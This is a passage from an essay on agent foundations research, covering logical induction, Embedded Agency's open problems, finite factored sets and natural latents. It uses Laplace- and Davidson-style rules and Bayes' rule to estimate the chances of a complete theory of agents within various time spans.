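Researchers disagree about how much this work matters for alignment. The 2016 paper compares logical induction to an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The five researchers who wrote the paper hoped engineers would one day relate practical systems to logical inductors in a similar way. One of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, apparently lost that hope. In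 the 2025 exchange about a hundred years of work, he called the result a technical insight of genius but no more valuable for alignment than miscellaneous philosophy, and he expected most people to disagree. David Manheim replied that it helped solve problems the field had originally called critical. He accepted that it does not align any AI system, but thought holding this against it was moving the goalposts.

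Manheim is right that the researchers reached a goal they had set in advance, which is relevant to judging their ability. Benson-Tilsen's point matters more for a forecast, because solving a subproblem doesn't bring the final theory closer if that theory turns out not to need the solution.

### Ten problems about agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019; first online in 2018) sets out what a theory of agents would still have to explain. It contrasts real agents with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It acts on its environment from outside, like someone playing a video game, and no computer could run it.

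*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a more recent framework for agents that learn alongside each other, explains what goes wrong if the environment contains a second AIXI. That environment is not among those the first AIXI considers, so the theorems about its performance no longer apply. In 2016 Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, solved a closely related problem in game theory by constructing a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to other strategies in the class. Game theorists had been able to do this only for small classes. The 2016 result may be the clearest example of agent foundations answering a question that outsiders had already asked.

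*Embedded Agency* itself is mainly a list of open problems:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | what would follow from an action the agent can prove it won't take; worlds that contain copies of the agent; choosing a policy in advance despite uncertainty about logic |
| Models of the world | combining logic with probability; using models at several levels of detail; keeping a goal when the agent's concepts change |
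| Delegation | trusting a more intelligent successor; learning someone else's goals; letting other people correct the system |
| Subsystems | searching for solutions without creating parts that work against the whole |

The first problem on the list is easy to underestimate. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

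Let S be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If S has a proof, the program will find it and take the $5. That makes S true, because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the program does not take the $10. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so it proves S by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

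The example shows that one natural way to define "what would happen if I did something else" fails, but it doesn't provide a better one. Demski and Garrabrant also still listed combining logic with probability as an open problem. Garrabrant was the lead author of the logical induction paper, so he evidently did not think it had fully solved that problem.

### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) proposes a definition of time. It builds on the work of Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer causes from statistics, and therefore which events came first. Pearl's method needs someone to choose the variables first, and an agent learning about its world has nobody to do that for it. Garrabrant's method starts with only a finite set of possible worlds and their probabilities.

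Factoring such a set means finding a group of variables for which each combination of values picks out exactly one world. We can factor the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 in only four ways: by the first and second digits, by the first digit and whether the two digits agree, by the second digit and whether they agree, or by a single variable with four values. The history of a variable is the smallest group of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's.

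For example, suppose one digit is a copy of the other, and we want to know which is the original. The original is 1 in 20% of cases, and the copyist makes a mistake in 10% of cases, whatever the original is. The data then look like this:

| | Copy is 0 | Copy is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original is 0 | 72% | 8% |
| Original is 1 | 2% | 18% |

Mistakes are equally common in both rows, but not in both columns. They make up about 3% of the cases where the copy is 0 and 31% of those where it is 1. If "mistake" is independent of the original, we can infer that their histories share no factors. The copy and the mistake together determine the original, so every factor in the original's history must be in the copy's history or the mistake's. None are in the mistake's, so they are all in the copy's. By the same argument, the copy's history also includes the mistake's. The original's history is therefore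 only part of the copy's, which means the original came first.

The main theorem covers the step from independence to separate histories. It shows that two variables share no history exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent. But real data come from only one distribution, in which independence can be a coincidence. For example, if the original digit were 1 in half the cases, mistakes would be equally common in the rows and in the columns, and the argument would place each digit before the other.

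This definition is exact, and it answers a question that can't be expressed in Pearl's basic method. But several of the theory's main results require a finite set, whereas position and temperature can take infinitely many values. Garrabrant left the application to agents for future work. In 2024 he and five co-authors, some of them at universities, published a paper developing the theory further.

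### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (2025) addresses another item on the list, how a goal can survive a change in an agent's concepts. It studies two agents that predict the same observations equally well but explain them with different hidden variables, and when one agent's variables can be translated into the other's.

Imagine two copies of the same newspaper page, each with its own smudges. A reader can recover the text from either copy, and once they know the text, the smudges on one copy reveal nothing about those on the other. The text is therefore a natural latent. In the exact case, a variable Λ is a natural latent of two observations X₁ and X₂ if

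Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂, and if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ. *Natural Latents* shows that these conditions are exactly what guarantees translation.

However, many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. The original and copied digits above are one example. They are related, but all four combinations occur, so nobody can work out the same fact about the pair with certainty from either digit alone. Most of the interesting cases are approximate, with an allowed margin of error. The theory would be useful for alignment if an AI system's concept of, say, a person were close to a natural latent that we also use. Theorems alone can't show whether this is true of real systems.

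### Solved or still open

Researchers now have exact definitions of notions that a theory of agents would probably use, including time, shared concepts and uncertainty about mathematics. Church and Gödel were further along in 1934, because each had a complete definition of computability, and the main question was whether it was correct. Agent foundations doesn't have two complete definitions of "agent" that anyone could try to prove equivalent. A forecaster should record its central problem as an open case, 12 years old if we count from MIRI's agenda.

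Ben Pace objected that the partial results are too thin for a field that has had ten years. But fields with partial results as good as those in agent foundations have both succeeded and failed. In 1912, 12 years after Hilbert asked for axioms of probability, mathematicians had little more than Borel's theorem about coin tosses and Broggi's flawed dissertation. Kolmogorov's book came 21 years later. In 1955, 12 years after the first paper on purpose and feedback, cybernetics had Ashby's homeostat and a close connection with information theory, but nobody ever completed its general theory.

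### Davidson's rule

To turn an open case into a forecast, we need a rule for how each year without a solution should change our expectations. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He started with even odds, as if he had already seen one success and one failure. After n real failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). Davidson pointed out that this is far too optimistic for research, since it gives any project a 91% chance of success within its first ten years.

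He kept Laplace's method but replaced the even odds with a lower first-year chance, f. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(1/f + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

Davidson applied his rule to AGI, so the figures below for agent foundations are new calculations. With f = 1/170, the yearly rate for famous conjectures, and n = 12, the chance of failing next year is 181/182, the year after that 182/183, and so on up to 190/191 in the tenth year. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except 181/191, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/191, or about 5%.

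| First-year chance | Start | Next 10 years | Next 30 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/170 | 2014 | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| 1/170 | 1944 | 4% | 11% | 28% |
| 1/50 | 2014 | 14% | 33% | 62% |
| 1/50 | 1944 | 7% | 19% | 43% |
| 1/1000 | 2014 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

A reasonable early start date is 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* gave exact conditions for rational choice. A first-year chance of 1/50 might suit someone who is impressed that computability and probability took only 36 and 33 years from Hilbert's list of problems, but who also takes cybernetics into account. The lowest value, 1/1000, is the bottom of the range Davidson favoured for AGI.

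The first-year chance, f, affects the ten-year forecast most. Varying f across the values in the table changes the forecast from 1% to 14%, while moving the start back by 70 years only lowers it from 5% to 4% when f is 1/170. The start matters more when f is high, because 82 years of failure is stronger evidence against an expectation of quick success than 12 years is.

The forecasts also depend on how we convert the half-life of 117 years into a first-year chance, f. The estimate from conjectures kept the yearly chance constant, which gave 1/170. Davidson's rule lowers the yearly chance as failures accumulate, so starting at 1/170 gives even odds of success only after 169 years. If we instead choose f to match the half-life under Davidson's rule, it becomes 1/118, and the three forecasts rise to 7%, 19% and 44%.

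Critics of the rule object that inventions don't have a steady chance of success. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people tried, but by the time Thomas Edison began work, other inventors had already made several. Defenders reply that Edison still had to test thousands of materials without knowing which would work. Davidson compared his rule with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the chance under his rule. Only 12 years have passed since MIRI's agenda, so if agent foundations needs several steps in order, 5% may be too high for the next ten years.

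In the table, we also assume that a solution exists. Davidson gave an initial probability of 10% to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. If we instead start at even odds between "soluble" and "dead end", as in the first calculation with Bayes' rule, the forecasts in the top row fall by slightly more than half, to about 3%, 7% and 17%.

### What twelve years without a solution prove

The lack of a solution so far counts strongly against some views about the problem and hardly at all against others. Suppose three people disagree about it. One gives it a constant yearly chance of 1/10, another gives it 1/170, and the third thinks it is hopeless. If each view starts with a probability of one third, Bayes' rule gives:

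| View | Chance of no solution in 12 years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of 1/10 | 28% | 33% | 13% |
| Yearly chance of 1/170 | 93% | 33% | 42% |
| Hopeless | 100% | 33% | 45% |

Twelve years without a solution are about 3.3 times as likely if the problem is very hard, with a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, as they are on the view that success would come quickly. Anyone who expected quick success in 2014 should therefore have lost most of that confidence. But those twelve years are only 1.07 times as likely if the problem is hopeless as they are if it is very hard. That ratio would reach three only after about 186 years without a solution.

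The partial results could be stronger evidence. If someone thinks a result as good as logical induction was twice as likely to appear if the problem is soluble as if it is a dead end, they should double the odds that it is soluble. That changes the estimate far more than the 12 years without a solution. The factor of two is a guess, and Benson-Tilsen would presumably choose a lower one. Even so, disagreements about the value of what researchers have found affect the estimate much more than the number of years they have spent looking.

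A forecaster who expects AI systems to speed up the search for definitions should raise the yearly chance from now on, but this doesn't change how to interpret the years before 2026, because AI systems could give little help then.

### Able researchers and hard problems

The same reasoning applies to the suspicion that the researchers are not good enough. Suppose that able people have a 1/170 chance of solving the problem each year, and less able people have a tenth of that chance. The chance of 12 years without a solution is then 93% for the first group and 99% for the second, so the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that the researchers are less able. If the problem were easy enough for able people to have a 1/10 chance each year, the figures would be 28% and 89%, and we would have good reason to doubt the researchers. A critic must therefore show that the problem is fairly easy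 before concluding that they lack ability.

Their published work is better evidence. Constructing a logical inductor was hard, and philosophers had been asking for something like it since 1950, which suggests that at least some of the researchers are very able. But a person who can solve one hard problem may still lack the ability or the ideas for a much harder one. MIRI also had only about four publicly visible researchers on these questions, so the first ten years amounted to roughly 40 person-years of work.

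### Many problems and partial answers

Defenders of the field could object that it has many problems, so treating it as a single conjecture is unfair. If we treat the ten problems in *Embedded Agency* as separate, each with a yearly chance of 1/170, we should expect about 0.7 solutions in 12 years. With a yearly chance of 1/10 we should expect about seven. A generous judge might count logical induction as one solution and a strict judge would count none, so the record is about what the rate for famous conjectures predicts. (Most of these problems were already in view by 2014, although the list came later.)

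A complete theory of agents is less likely to arrive soon if it needs answers to many separate problems. If a problem has a constant 1/170 chance of being solved each year, it has a 45% chance of being solved within a hundred years. Ten independent problems have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of all being solved in that time. Demski and Garrabrant would reject the assumption that the problems are independent, because they regard the four areas as parts of one problem. If a single idea answered all ten questions, the chance would return to 45%. Turing's definition similarly helped answer several questions in logic.

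Another objection is that engineers may not need the whole theory. The researcher who in 2021 gave his alignment plan better than even odds of working expected most of the benefit to come from gradually becoming less confused. If time ran short, he planned to spend the last year or two building something from the best understanding available. Researchers reach partial answers much more often than complete theories, so the table's forecasts would be too low for partial answers.

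This is a good objection if its supporters specify in advance which partial answers would be enough. Otherwise they can count whatever appears as a success. One candidate is an exact definition of a system that lets people correct it, and a proof that the system will still allow this after it modifies itself. If that alone would be enough, and it is as hard as a typical famous conjecture, the chance of having it within ten years is again about 5%. If any one of three such answers would be enough, and their chances are independent, the chance is about 15%.
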